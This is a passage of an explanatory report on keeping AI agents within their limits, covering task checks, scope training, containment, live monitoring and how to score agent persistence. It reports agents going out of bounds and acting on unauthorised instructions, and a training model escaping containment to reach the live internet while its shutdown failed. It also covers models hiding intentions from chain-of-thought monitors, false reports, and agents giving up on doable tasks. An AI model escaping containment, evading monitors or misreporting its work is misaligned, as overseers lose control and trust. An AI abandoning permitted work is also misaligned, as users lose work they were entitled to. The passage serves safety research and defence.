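In office work, wrongly stopping does less harm if the agent asks its manager for help before giving up, because she can often remove the obstacle. She can do this more easily if the agent says what it tried and what it would need.

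### Checking the task first

Agents would have to stop less often if testers set fewer broken tasks. UK AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The most direct check is for someone to solve the task that way first. Testers also need to check during the run, because a working task can break later, as it did for Anthropic's research model.

This kind of check doesn't work for tasks that nobody has solved. Testers could drop those tasks, but they would lose some of their most informative tests, such as the Zero Energy range, which clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors.

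A better option may be to keep unsolved tasks in a separate group, with shorter time limits, a tested way to exit and the strictest containment. In July, these precautions would have covered nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Testers can also look for conflicting instructions. In the NanoGPT case, anyone who read OpenAI's instructions alongside the contest's could have noticed the conflict, and OpenAI could have resolved it by saying which took priority.

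Better tasks would help, but some of the UK institute's agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. In real use, people will also keep asking agents for files that don't exist and figures nobody has published.

### Training agents to respect limits

Developers therefore want agents to respect limits even when a task is broken. OpenAI is developing training environments that teach agents to keep to their original task and permissions after they encounter exposed credentials, new tools or persuasive peers. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the "GO" that one agent took as permission in July.

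OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for stepping in while a model is still training. Some would require immediate containment, while others would allow OpenAI to correct the problem during the run or before the next one.

Training can include only some of the situations an agent will meet, so it matters whether its lessons carry over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some do. They trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from acting.

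Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. A model may therefore apply a limit more widely if it learns the reasons for the limit than if it only practises examples.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark the agents had not used during development, in longer behavioural audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

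However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. A benchmark can test whether a model flatters its user in a few exchanges, but it is much harder to build one that tests what an agent does when it has been stuck for two days and has just found someone's password.

Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Lindsey observes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

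Anthropic's incidents support this caution. Anthropic had described the motivated reasoning and recklessness behind them in earlier system cards, but had not trained these problems away.

These findings are compatible, because how well training carries over may depend on what the model learned and how different the new situation is. A developer could test this by training an agent on some types of barrier, such as refused files and exposed passwords, and testing it on others, such as website sign-up checks and pressure from other agents. If the agent respected only the barriers it was trained on, it would not have learned to stay within scope in general.

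### Stronger containment and live monitoring

Training may fail in a situation nobody foresaw, so testers also need to limit what an agent can reach. UK AISI believes good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test it. The institute already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is adding them to its simulated networks. Its testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test.

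OpenAI made larger changes. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its sandboxes and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. The company designed the new network controls to stop an agent that takes over one service from using it to reach the internet or other internal networks.

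OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

An hour could make a big difference, because the agents took several hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. The main drawback of the monitoring is that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches.

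The new arrangements failed an early test. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model in training was answering a research question using a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filtering, reached the live internet and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

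In this case, the response failed even though the alarm worked. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The model that had reached the chatbot did not return to training, and OpenAI planned a new training run with more alignment work.

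Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that models in training now use a stored version of the web. A stored copy alone would not have prevented the September escape, because OpenAI had already given that agent one. Preventing a similar escape depends mainly on whether any path to the live internet remains.

OpenAI used its own strongest models to look for such paths. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. This search can't prove that no weaknesses remain. According to KSL, METR and Redwood Research also reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October.

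By November, OpenAI had set up research jobs to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This addresses the slow shutdown in September, although a person may need much longer than 35 seconds to decide to give the order.

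OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even a rough safety case can be useful. After the September escape, the wrong assumption was easier to find because OpenAI had written its assumptions down.

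Monitoring may become harder as models improve. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on chains of thought, which don't always reveal a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their chains of thought, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

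A model may also write down less of its reasoning. Lindsey points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to monitor what happens inside a model.

Live monitoring also interrupts acceptable work. OpenAI deliberately made the first monitor for its long-running model cautious, then adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Users can let the model continue after a false alarm. In July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. But it had tested the monitor on only a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the monitor catches unfamiliar failures.

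### Persistence within scope

Users want an agent that keeps looking for permitted routes and leaves the forbidden ones alone. To find out whether a remedy achieves this, a developer has to measure completed work and broken limits together, on both possible and impossible tasks. Suppose it tests three agents on 800 possible tasks and 200 impossible ones:

| Result | Agent that never gives up | Agent that stops early | Agent that persists within scope |
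| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible tasks finished within scope | 640 | 400 | 620 |
| Possible tasks ended with an honest stop | 120 | 400 | 175 |
| Impossible tasks ended with an honest stop | 100 | 200 | 190 |
| Tasks with a broken limit or a false report | 140 | 0 | 15 |

This made-up example shows why a single score can mislead. If the developer counts only finished work, the first agent scores higher. Its lead could grow if the developer checks only the answers, because some of the 140 bad runs may have produced correct ones. If the developer counts only broken limits and false reports, the second agent scores better, although it gives up on half the tasks it could have done.

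The third agent finishes only 20 fewer tasks than the first and has 125 fewer bad runs, so most users would probably prefer it. Choosing between the second and third agents is harder. The third finishes 220 more tasks but has 15 bad runs, about one for every 15 extra tasks. That might be acceptable if the bad runs were harmless retries after a refusal, but not if they exposed patients' records, so the developer also needs to record how serious each violation was.

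The tests should include long runs, because models can forget their instructions. They should also include types of barrier that the agent did not encounter in training. Reviewers should check the agent's actions as well as its answer.
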